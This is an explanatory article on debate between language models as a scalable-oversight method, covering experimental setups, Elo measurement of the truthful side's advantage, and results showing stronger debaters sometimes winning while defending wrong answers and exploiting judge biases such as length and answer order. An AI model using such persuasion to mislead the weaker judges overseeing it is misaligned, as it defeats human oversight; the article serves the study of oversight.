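# Do truthful positions win more often as language-model debaters grow stronger?

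## How does a judged debate between language models work?

In a judged debate, two language models argue for opposite answers to a question. The judge, a person or a weaker model, knows less than the debaters or reasons less well. It reads the exchange and picks the answer it finds more believable. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisors can no longer check unaided. If the debater with the correct answer wins more often as both debaters grow more skilled, then a weak judge can supervise strong models. If skill helps the other side as much or more, debate gets no more reliable as models improve and could become less so.

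### Why use a weaker judge at all?

Developers train language models partly on human approval. People compare outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses cases where they can't. A person can demonstrate the right behaviour on easy tasks but can only recognise it on harder ones, such as making a robot do a backflip. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to spot, so someone has to point it out, and that objection may also be flawed. Two competing agents can point out the flaws in each other's arguments.

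In one version, two agents see the question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every destination, because the debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't evaluate a professional's move, but can watch two strong players continue from it and count the score at the end.

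The proposal rests on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep the false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They also gave a formal argument from complexity theory, which a later section covers. The claim does not by itself imply that the truthful side's lead grows with skill. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) say in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this also requires the ability to refute to keep pace with the general ability to argue. The method would fail if a model's ability to invent false stories improved faster than its ability to refute them.

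### One debate, step by step

Much of the experimental work takes its questions from the reading-comprehension dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced in *QuALITY*. The multiple-choice questions are about long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories of thousands of words. Experimenters mostly use the HARD subset. Raters judged 92.8% of its questions answerable and unambiguous, and said that 81.3% required reading at least a long paragraph or two of the text. They said about a quarter required a third of the text or more. A debater therefore usually can't settle a question by quoting one sentence, and has to choose which passages to show.

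Arnesen and colleagues print a debate about why a family is travelling together in Gunn's (1956) story *The Gravity Business*. One debater must argue that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other that they hope to make money. Anyone who reads the story can tell that the second debater has the truthful side. The family is prospecting for uranium in a cheap spaceship, and one of them complains that the trip "was going to make us all filthy rich". The only missionaries are in a river-crossing puzzle that the grandfather plays with.

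The debate starts with both debaters receiving the question, the two answers, the full story and an assigned side. The judge receives the question and the answers but not the story. Both debaters then write an opening speech at the same time, neither seeing the other's. The missionary debater quotes a woman in the family who talks of building up a community and having all the babies they want. The words are genuine, but in Gunn's story she says them after the ship has failed to take off, when she is making the best of being stuck. The money debater quotes the grandfather boasting of the hundred million dollars he made. This is genuine too, and almost as far off the point, since he made that money earlier by inventing the ship's drive. (Software marks for the judge which quotations match the text; how much hangs on that is a question for later.)

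In the second turn, each debater sees both openings and replies. The missionary debater dismisses the grandfather's remark as a personal grievance and falsely claims that the story mentions no financial motive. The money debater answers that the woman was talking about having children, not colonisation. The judge then reads all four speeches, with the debaters in random order, picks a side and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%.

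In the abridged transcript, the truthful debater never cites the "filthy rich" line from the story, which would have refuted its opponent's claim. Both debaters had the story, but the judge did not. Arguing for the truth gave the debater better evidence, but it still had to find that evidence, which is one reason to expect skill to matter.

Other teams run the procedure with different settings. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used three rounds, so that a debater could criticise in the second and defend itself in the third. Each debater had a scratchpad for working out its strategy, which neither its opponent nor the judge could read. The team capped arguments at 150 words and whole transcripts at 900. The caps matter because model judges favour longer arguments even when they are worse. The order of the answers also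 sways model judges, so the team ran each judgement twice with the order swapped.

When debaters write simultaneously, neither has the advantage of speaking last. That advantage may be small. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, also tested debates in which the debaters took turns, and found no significant difference in how often the judge was right.

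### Truthful by assignment

The "truthful side" in these experiments is the debater assigned the correct answer, regardless of what the model believes or how honestly it argues. That side can still misquote, exaggerate, or defend the right answer for a bad reason, as the debater in the example about the grandfather's millions did.

Assigning sides departs from the original design. Irving and colleagues let each agent choose its own answer, and both could choose the same one. They saw it as an advantage that neither agent was rewarded for deceiving, and hoped that training would lead both to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. For experiments, though, they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie. Assigning sides tests whether debate rewards honesty before anyone relies on it to do so. If the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and an agent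 trained to play well should end up honest.

Debaters are sometimes assigned answers they would not have chosen. When Kenton and colleagues asked their debater model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to answer the questions directly, it chose correctly 88% of the time on tasks with a source article, which it could read. On the other questions in those tasks, roughly one in eight, the debater assigned the correct answer was arguing against the answer the model had chosen. They also analysed what they call open debate, where one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the opponent defends the other.

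The opposite mismatch is more of a worry when interpreting the results. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned the wrong answer often conceded. They reduced the problem by reworking the instructions and using the most tempting wrong answer for each question, so that the models had something to argue. But developers had fine-tuned all these models to be honest, among other things, and a model that resists defending a false answer makes the truthful side look stronger than it would against one that defends it readily.

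### What researchers compare debate with

Judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer, is hard to interpret without a comparison. In the simplest one, the judge answers alone, with just the question and the two options. Accuracy then reflects guessing and what the judge already knows, and if debate doesn't improve on it, the judge has learned nothing from the debate. At the other extreme, the judge reads the full text and there are no debaters. The gap between accuracy in that setting and accuracy with debate shows how much the judge loses by learning about the story only through two debaters who each argue for one side.

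In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this setup in a study where human debaters quoted from a text that the judge couldn't read. The consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50%. Consultancy represents a bad case of ordinary training on human approval, where one model argues for its answer and the evaluator has no help finding flaws. Arnesen and colleagues told their judge to mark an answer wrong if a consultant who really had the correct side would have found better arguments.

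The results from Khan and colleagues give a sense of the distances involved.

| Condition | What the judge gets | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | One side's case | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | Both sides' cases | 76% | 88% |
| Full text | The story itself | 92.5% | at least 89% (expected) |

The team did not run the last condition with people, so that human figure comes from the annotators of *QuALITY*. The team expected 89% to be a lower bound because it had kept only the clearest questions. The model judge did little better than chance with a consultant, which makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about their own results, saying that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over the judge working alone.

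Consultancy also differs from debate in several ways, so a gap between their results doesn't show which difference caused it. Arnesen and colleagues added two intermediate conditions to separate the effects of these differences. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer on separate occasions, and the experimenters average the two verdicts. Any gain over a single consultant comes from having evidence on both sides. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together and can compare them directly. Neither consultant sees the other's speeches, so the remaining difference from debate is chiefly rebuttal, along with whatever the debaters learned from training against an opponent.

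### Knowing more and reasoning better

The proposal is meant for models that reason better than their judges, but few such models existed in 2018. Irving and colleagues therefore suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for better reasoning. They tried this on images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image and claimed different digits, then took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the two agents, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time, even though the dishonest agent could pick whichever false digit worked best, as long as it committed to that digit at the start. When the dishonest agent could change its claim during the game, the honest agent won 74.4% of the time.

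The hidden-story experiments also rely on an information gap. The judge and debater can even be the same model, as long as only the debater can read the text. This setup is convenient but artificial, and the artificiality could help either side. A liar benefits because the judge can't detect an invented plot by thinking harder. But a well-chosen passage often settles the question immediately in favor of the truthful side, and a dispute over a long calculation may have no equivalent passage.

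In a debate with a reasoning gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the debaters are more capable. Kenton and colleagues tested this with questions in mathematics, science and logic, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and weaker models such as GPT-3.5 as judges. Because no text is hidden, there is no full-text condition, and the main comparison is with the judge working alone. This setup is closer to the situation the proposal was written for. A debate that works across an information gap may still fail here, because the judge has to follow the argument as well as read the evidence.

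Some researchers also use "debate" for a method in which several models exchange answers and revise them, often until they agree, in the hope that the group will be more accurate than one model alone. No model has to defend an answer it would otherwise drop, and no weaker judge has to decide between them. Because these studies don't test whether a judge can tell which of two stronger models is right, their results have little bearing on the truthful side's chances of winning.

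### Making a debater stronger

To test whether truthful positions win more often as debaters become more skilled, experimenters need debaters of varying skill, which they rank by wins and losses using an Elo rating, as in chess. They have four main ways to produce such debaters, all of which can work without telling anyone which answer is correct. This is essential because debate is meant for questions where nobody would know the correct answer.

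The simplest way to make a debater stronger is to use a better base model, such as GPT-4-Turbo in place of GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the tournament that Khan and colleagues ran among 20 debaters, the choice of base model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else. But changing the base model changes reading, reasoning, style and everything else at once, so it is hard to tell which ability made the debater more persuasive.

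Best-of-N selects among a model's outputs without changing the model. The debater writes N versions of an argument, and a scoring model keeps the one it rates most persuasive. Khan and colleagues used up to 32 versions, though for GPT-4-Turbo the gains levelled off after 16. Their scoring model, like the judge, had no access to the story, so it selected for arguments that would convince someone who hadn't read it.

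In critique and refinement, a second model writes several criticisms of a draft argument, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to rewrite the draft. This made debaters more persuasive than no help did, but less persuasive than best-of-N did.

A model can be trained to win debates. Arnesen and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3 8B, debate copies of itself and write two versions of each speech on one side. They played out the debate from each version and scored that version by the judge's final confidence in that side. Training then made the model more likely to write speeches like the higher-scoring one, whether the side it defended was right or wrong.

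## How is the truthful side's advantage measured?

All four methods make a debater better at winning over a judge. What that does for the truth is a separate matter, and people who discuss debate tend to run together four different claims about it:

- The truthful side wins more than half of its debates.
- The truthful side's advantage widens as the debaters grow more skilled.
- The judge picks the correct answer more often as the debaters grow more skilled.
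- A truthful debater beats an untruthful one who is more skilled.

Truthful debaters might win 70% of the time at every skill level, so their advantage would not grow as debaters get stronger. Or they might win more often against equals as both sides improve, but still lose to anyone who argues much better than they do.

### From wins to ratings

Khan and colleagues begin with the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so a debater could owe its win rate to the answers it drew. The team therefore ran every match twice, with the debaters exchanging answers the second time, and averaged the results:

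average win rate of A = (A's win rate with one set of answers + A's win rate with the other set) / 2

If this is above one half, A is more persuasive than its opponent, at least to that judge. The calculation needs no answer key. Later work, such as *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), reuses the definition.

A win rate describes one pair of debaters. To put 20 of them on a common scale, the team gave each an Elo rating, under which

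predicted win rate of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

and searched for the ratings whose predictions came closest to the observed win rates. Only differences between ratings mean anything, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes. Add 1,000 to every rating and no prediction changes. Someone has to choose a zero point, and Khan and colleagues chose Claude 2.1 without best-of-N or critiques. The 400 is a convention from chess, as Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Kenton and colleagues divided by 500 instead, so the same gap in points stands for a smaller lead in their results.

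| Gap in rating | Win rate, dividing by 400 (Khan and colleagues) | Win rate, dividing by 500 (Kenton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 57% | 56% |
| 100 | 64% | 61% |
| 200 | 76% | 72% |
| 400 | 91% | 86% |

Measuring the truthful-side advantage does take an answer key. Each debater now counts as two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the incorrect answer, and each player has its own rating:

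predicted win rate of truthful A against untruthful B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's incorrect rating − A's correct rating) / 400))

truthful-side advantage of A = A's correct rating − A's incorrect rating

That last difference is a forecast of what would happen if a debater played against itself. A cross-play tournament has no such matches, so it doesn't measure the difference directly.

### What the advantage means for the judge

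In self-play with assigned sides, one copy of the model defends the correct answer in every debate, and the judge is right exactly when it picks that copy. Judge accuracy and the truthful side's win rate are therefore the same number. Putting one debater's two ratings into the formula gives

judge accuracy in self-play = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage / 400))

An advantage of 100 points means that the judge is right about 64% of the time, and 200 points means about 76%. In debates between equals, the advantage and the judge's accuracy therefore measure the same thing on different scales. The higher the accuracy, the more points it takes to improve it further. Going from 60% to 70% takes 77 extra points, and going from 90% to 95% takes 130. Accuracy can therefore appear to level off while the advantage grows steadily.

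Khan and colleagues calculated the ratings from cross-play on 291 questions and measured judge accuracy in self-play on 400 others. If a debater's ratings imply a judge accuracy of 70%, the judge should be right in roughly 70% of that debater's self-play debates, allowing for differences in difficulty between the two sets of questions. A large mismatch would mean that the ratings don't describe how these debaters perform.

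### A more skilled liar

None of this covers debates between unequal opponents. In an invented example, a strong debater is rated 250 when truthful and 100 when untruthful, and a weak one is rated 50 and −20. The table gives the truthful side's chance of winning each pairing.

| Truthful side | Against the weak debater (−20) | Against the strong debater (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak debater (50) | 60% | 43% |
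| Strong debater (250) | 83% | 70% |

The truthful side's advantage grows from 70 points to 150 as debaters become more skilled, and the judge's accuracy in self-play rises from 60% to 70%. But when a strong debater lies and a weak one tells the truth, the strong debater wins 57% of the time.

A debater's skill can be defined as the midpoint of its two ratings. The untruthful debater is the favourite when its skill exceeds its opponent's by more than the average of the two debaters' advantages. Here the lead is 160 points and the average advantage is 110, so the untruthful debater is the favourite.

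Real debaters can differ by this much. In the tournament that Khan and colleagues ran, Claude 2.1 with critique and refinement beat an unaided GPT-3.5-Turbo 86.5% of the time, averaged over debates in which Claude had the correct answer and debates in which it had the incorrect one. Even if Claude won every debate of the first kind, it must have won 73% of the second, so GPT-3.5-Turbo won at most 27% of the debates in which it had the correct answer.

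This should worry anyone who hopes that a weaker, trusted model could keep a stronger one honest by arguing against it. It is not an objection to debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, with two equally capable agents.

### What would the judge have said anyway?

The truthful side can win more than half of the debates even when the judge would have been right more often alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer both before and after they read a debate. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing about little-known scientific and technological developments. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the truthful side won 79% of the time, but the judge had been right 85% of the time before reading the debates. This drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance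 (p = 0.068). With GPT-5.2 as the judge, accuracy rose from 85% to 90%.

Accuracy is misleading for a different reason when models choose their own answers. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical protocol in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so this judge would be more than 90% accurate without checking any of the answers.

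One proposed metric, the agent score difference, measures the reward for honesty directly. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after a model argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 after the same model argues for that instead. The score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A positive score means the model persuades the judge more by telling the truth. When two identical debaters write simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy argues for the truth, so the two probabilities add up to one and the score carries the same information as the judge's verdict. In consultancy the two cases produce different transcripts, and the judge may well believe the consultant in both. Comparing plain accuracy between debate and consultancy therefore requires an assumption about how often the consultant would lie.

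In a proposer-critic debate, one model offers an answer and another may agree or disagree. This format needs another measure because the judge rules on a single answer, and a strong proposer is usually right. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one proposer could solve 74% of the programming problems by itself. A judge that approved every answer from a proposer with that success rate would be 74% accurate without reading any of them.

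Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 instead, which averages the judge's F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of cases deserving that verdict that receive it. The judge that approves everything scores zero on "incorrect" verdicts, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.42. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies training with feedback from a model judge, tracks the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient. This coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and stays near zero when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

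### The bottom and the top of the range

If the judge knows nothing about the subject, a debater that writes random words wins half the time whichever side it argues, so being on the truthful side gives it no advantage. Any set of debaters that includes some near this level and some that can quote a story competently will therefore show the advantage rising with skill, but that rise shows only that debate works better when the debaters make sense.

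A judge's own knowledge changes where the advantage starts. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' study got 60% right unaided. They would ignore the random writer and go with their own guess, so even the random writer would have an advantage of about 70 points. Skilled debaters could push the advantage up or down from there.

For supervising stronger models, the slope among the strongest debaters matters most. A straight line fitted to all the debaters can hide it, because an advantage that levelled off would still slope upward on average. Engels and colleagues model skill at a game as flat until a player is capable enough to play at all, then rising, then flat again once extra ability stops helping. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, whatever their other abilities. When fitting their data, they used a statistical test to choose between a straight line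 and one that levels off.

Ratings are also least useful for separating debaters at the top. The three best debaters in Khan and colleagues' tournament were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, every match between them finished within one percentage point of 50–50, a gap of about six rating points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows how fragile such a ranking can be. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's votes, removing fewer than 0.05% of the match-ups was enough to change the leader. The paper found the same fragility in basketball results.

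### Two measurements from one set of wins

Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both plot each debater's advantage against its overall rating and look for an upward trend. But the two numbers come from the same matches, so a lucky run of verdicts affects both. Luck when arguing for correct answers raises both the rating and the advantage, while luck when arguing for incorrect answers raises the rating but lowers the advantage.

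The overall rating is roughly the average of the two ratings. Under that approximation, the covariance between advantage and overall rating is half the variance of the correct ratings minus half the variance of the incorrect ratings. The plot therefore slopes upward exactly when debaters differ more in how well they argue for correct answers than in how well they argue for incorrect ones. Random error adds to the variance, so noisier correct ratings can create a trend where none exists, and noisier incorrect ratings can hide a real one.

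The ratings have sizeable sampling errors. Over 291 questions, chance typically moves a win rate near 50% by about three percentage points, or around 20 rating points. Near 90%, each percentage point corresponds to almost three times as many rating points. Khan and colleagues estimated 40 ratings, two for each debater, from 80 win rates. Kenton and colleagues, with five debaters and 512 sampled pairings, used a different fitting method because it coped better with few games. The best protection against these errors is to measure skill and the truthful side's advantage on separate debates, so the self-play results on fresh questions deserve more weight than the plot of advantage against rating.

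The truthful side's advantage can also widen because the untruthful side gets worse, as when models concede instead of defending an incorrect answer. Khan and colleagues therefore advise tuning debaters for overall rating rather than judge accuracy, since a debater that concedes half its debates gets a poor rating. They also found that telling the untruthful debater to be deceptive raised judge accuracy, usually because the debater then admitted to defending the wrong answer. Reporting separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers shows whether the truthful side improved or the untruthful side got worse.

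### Each judge has its own scale

A rating measures success with a particular judge. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same tournament transcripts. In one match, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 and critiques faced GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-2. The stronger debater won 83% of the time according to the GPT-4-Turbo judge and 71% according to the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge. Those win rates correspond to rating gaps of 274 and 156 points. A weaker judge tends to shrink the gaps between ratings, so point differences can't be compared across judges.

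Human judges may not rank debaters in the same order as model judges. The model judges rated Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 at 79, well above GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 at −60. Human judges had very similar accuracy on debates by each, which led Khan and colleagues to conclude that different things persuade humans and models. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and suspected that the judges preferred text from their own family of models.

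Standard rating methods assume that all verdicts are equally reliable. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) drops this assumption when several models act as judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) raises the related concern that a judge's prior beliefs affect how easily it can be persuaded. As a check, GPT-5-chat compared standalone arguments by the same model, one for a position the model believed and one for a position it didn't. This removes the effect of the debate, but the judge is still a model with its own preferences.

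### Length and position

Some of a debater's apparent skill comes from the length of its arguments. Khan and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and ran a tournament among the six resulting debaters. Ratings rose with word count. The team had already found that critique and refinement lengthened arguments, and couldn't tell at first whether the higher win rate that followed came from better arguments or longer ones. If length helps both sides equally, it raises a debater's overall rating without changing the truthful side's advantage, which makes a real link between skill and truth harder to see.

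The order of the answers can distort accuracy more directly. According to Kenton and colleagues, whenever Khan's team used a single order, it put the correct answer first. A judge that favours the first answer would then seem more accurate than it is. Judging each debate in both orders, as Khan's team did for its main results, removes this advantage, but the bias still pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose a judge decides a fifth of debates by order alone and picks the truthful side in 80% of the rest. Its reported accuracy would be 74%. If more skilled debaters got the judge to decide every debate on the arguments, accuracy would rise to 80% even if the truthful side argued no better relative to its opponent.

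## Did the advantage widen in debates about hidden stories?

The advantage widened in debates about hidden stories. Among the debaters that Khan and colleagues tested in late 2023, greater skill helped the truthful side more than the untruthful side. The trend is clear across the whole range of debaters but hard to see among the best. Earlier experiments on the same dataset were less encouraging, and two found no benefit from debate.

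### Short debates between people

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer to *QuALITY* questions. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three passages from the story. The judges were 194 online workers with 90 seconds per question. They didn't have time to read the whole story, but it wasn't hidden from them because they could search it.

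The workers rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the writers' chosen passages, and the story with both the passages and the arguments. The passages raised accuracy, but the arguments did not raise it further, and workers did best with passages and no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but they were no more accurate than the rest.

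The writers had worked independently, so none of them pointed out flaws in another's case. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether rebuttal would help. They added a round of counter-arguments, allowed five minutes per judgement, and kept only the better half of an initial pool of 32 judges. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly when they saw the story and passages but no arguments, 72.8% with opening arguments, and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

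A more likely explanation than bad writing is that the judges didn't need the debaters much, since they had the key passages and a few minutes with the text. Elasky and colleagues also note that debate helps less in this kind of task when the judge can see the passage. The writing was not the problem, because when the team rated a sample of the arguments out of ten, both sides averaged above seven, and the side with the correct answer scored higher. Neither experiment compared debaters of different skill, so they don't show whether the truthful side gains from greater skill.

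### Student debaters and GPT-4

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges never saw the story, but they could question both sides and decide when to stop. Each extra round slightly reduced their score. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

The team then used GPT-4 in place of the earlier debaters and kept human judges. The judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference.

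GPT-4 was a poor debater by several measures. The two sides together could quote up to 500 characters per round, of which human debaters used 362 on new material and GPT-4 used 127. About 35% of what GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated its earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated its engagement with its opponent's arguments 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters.

GPT-4 was also a poor liar. Human consultants defending the incorrect answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the incorrect answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one, because its lies were easy to spot and its weak arguments for the correct answer left them in doubt.

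The team took the rise from 78% to 84% as evidence that debate works better with more skilled debaters. This evidence is weak because chance alone typically produces a gap of about five percentage points between samples of this size, and the team found no significant difference between GPT-4 and human debates. People also differ from GPT-4 in ways other than skill, such as how readily they defend a falsehood.

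The judges' mistakes give more reason to think that skill would help the truthful side. Judges got about two dozen of the human debates wrong, and in 46% of those the truthful debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. A better debater would have used it. But a better opponent might also have misled the judges more effectively, and the team acknowledged that mistakes by the untruthful side may have contributed to the judges' high accuracy.

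### Twenty debaters in forty matches

A proper test of skill needs many debaters that do the same task at different skill levels. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models: seven versions each of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo and one of Claude 1.3. The versions differed in their use of best-of-N and critiques.

The team used a Swiss tournament, in which each round pairs players with similar records who haven't yet met. This took four rounds of ten matches, compared with the 190 matches needed to pair every debater with every other. Debaters argued 291 questions from both sides in each match, so GPT-4-Turbo judged 23,280 debates in total.

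The debaters varied widely in skill. Chaining together the published win rates gives unaided GPT-3.5-Turbo a rating roughly 400 points below the best versions of GPT-4-Turbo, so it would win about one debate in eleven against them, averaged over both sides.

Debaters were more persuasive with the correct answer than with the incorrect one, and the difference grew with their overall rating. In self-play on the 400 other questions, judge accuracy also rose with the tournament rating, and the correlation was strong. This result is more convincing because it doesn't reuse the matches used to calculate the ratings. The upward trend also appeared with two other models as judges. In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

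Khan and colleagues chart each debater's advantage but don't give numbers for it. Judge accuracy gives a rough idea of its size for the strongest debater. The model judge was right in 76% of the debates produced by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, which corresponds to an advantage of almost 200 points. The 76%, the 54% for consultancy and the 48% for the judge alone all come from only the 47 questions that the human judges also saw. Debate also beat consultancy on the larger set of 400 questions.

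The team kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and found unambiguous, and that most hurried readers had got wrong. This filter is sensible for an experiment that needs a right answer, but it also made a clear result more likely, because the story always contained enough evidence to establish the truth and a skilled debater could find it.

### When the stronger debater had the wrong answer

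The tournament also paired debaters of unequal strength. The published win rates average over arguing for the correct and the incorrect answer, but they still imply a minimum for how often the stronger debater won with the incorrect answer, as in the earlier example of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Average win rate | Minimum win rate with incorrect answers |
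|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 with critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, unaided | 86.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 with critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-2 | 83% | 66% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, unaided | 77% | 55% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 with critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | 72.5% | 45% |

In at least four of the 40 matches, then, the stronger debater won more than half of the debates in which it defended the wrong answer. The true figures are probably higher than these minimums. For example, if the two debaters in the third row had an average truthful-side advantage of 100 points, the rating formula implies that GPT-4-Turbo won about 74% of the debates in which it defended the wrong answer.

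The fourth row has the most troubling result. Both debaters are the same model, and the only difference is that one picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. That debater won most of the time when it argued for the wrong answer.

The widening advantage concerns debaters of equal skill, and these matches show how much depends on keeping them equal.

### People as judges

The human trial began with 30 recruits, who practised for a week on easier questions and saw the right answers afterwards. The team kept 21 of them based on how often they agreed with the other judges and how well they wrote their explanations. It ignored accuracy to avoid relying on an answer key. Over the next four weeks, the judges answered 47 questions without feedback, recording their confidence and explaining each choice. Each judge read a newly generated transcript, even when others had the same question.

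People were right in 88% of debates, compared with 78% of consultancies and 60% when they answered alone, on a separate set of 24 questions. An 88% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 350 points, far more than the same kind of debater had with the model judge, though some of that advantage reflects what people could guess without a debate.

In one version of the trial, judges could question the debaters between rounds. Accuracy was identical with and without questions, which surprised the team because judges should learn more when they can ask about what they doubt. Debate beat consultancy in both versions, though more narrowly when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048, versus p = 0.001 without).

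Khan and colleagues read every transcript that led a judge to the wrong answer. In 67% of the debates they read, the truthful debater had chosen poor quotes, often leaving out a line from the story that proved the correct answer or exposed a false claim. In 26%, the truthful debater hadn't properly answered its opponent, and in 25%, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. A single mistake could have several causes. They concluded that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did.

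This is a good reason to expect better debaters to produce better verdicts, but the team didn't do the same for debates that the judges got right. In some of those, the untruthful debater may have missed a chance to win, and greater skill would correct that kind of mistake too.

The trial also tested the effect of debater skill directly. People made a further 519 judgements after reading debates and consultancies by two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. They judged the debates less accurately than in any of the team's experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. So people, too, reached better verdicts when stronger models debated. But the evidence is coarse, because the questions differed between experiments and accuracy was much the same for both weaker debaters despite their different ratings.

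### Does the trend continue at the top?

Best-of-N helped strong models much less than weak ones. With 16 drafts, GPT-3.5-Turbo gained about 210 rating points over its rating without best-of-N, Claude 2.1 gained about 110, and GPT-4-Turbo gained between 70 and 90. GPT-4-Turbo did not improve further with more drafts. Khan and colleagues suspected that they had partly caused this by raising the randomness of the sampling for the largest batch, which may have made the drafts too varied.

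As a result, the seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo span about a fifth of the tournament's range, which is too narrow to show much of a trend. With 400 questions and accuracy near 76%, chance typically moves a debater's result by two percentage points, which corresponds to about 20 points of advantage. A real but modest rise or fall across the seven versions could therefore be hard to distinguish from noise.

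Arnesen and colleagues describe the relationship between skill and accuracy in this experiment as "ambiguous" for models at the level of GPT-4, which seems fair. Still, the trend doesn't depend on GPT-3.5-Turbo's weakness, because accuracy also rose with persuasiveness when Khan and colleagues plotted only the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. But that plot combines two models, so it doesn't show whether the trend holds within the stronger one.

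The results also depended on which model scored the drafts. In the main tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the drafts and judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base, a version not trained to follow instructions, selected the drafts instead, accuracy fell and was less strongly linked to debater skill. Some of the gain from best-of-N therefore came from tailoring arguments to the judge. That tailoring helped the truthful side more in this tournament, but it may not always do so.

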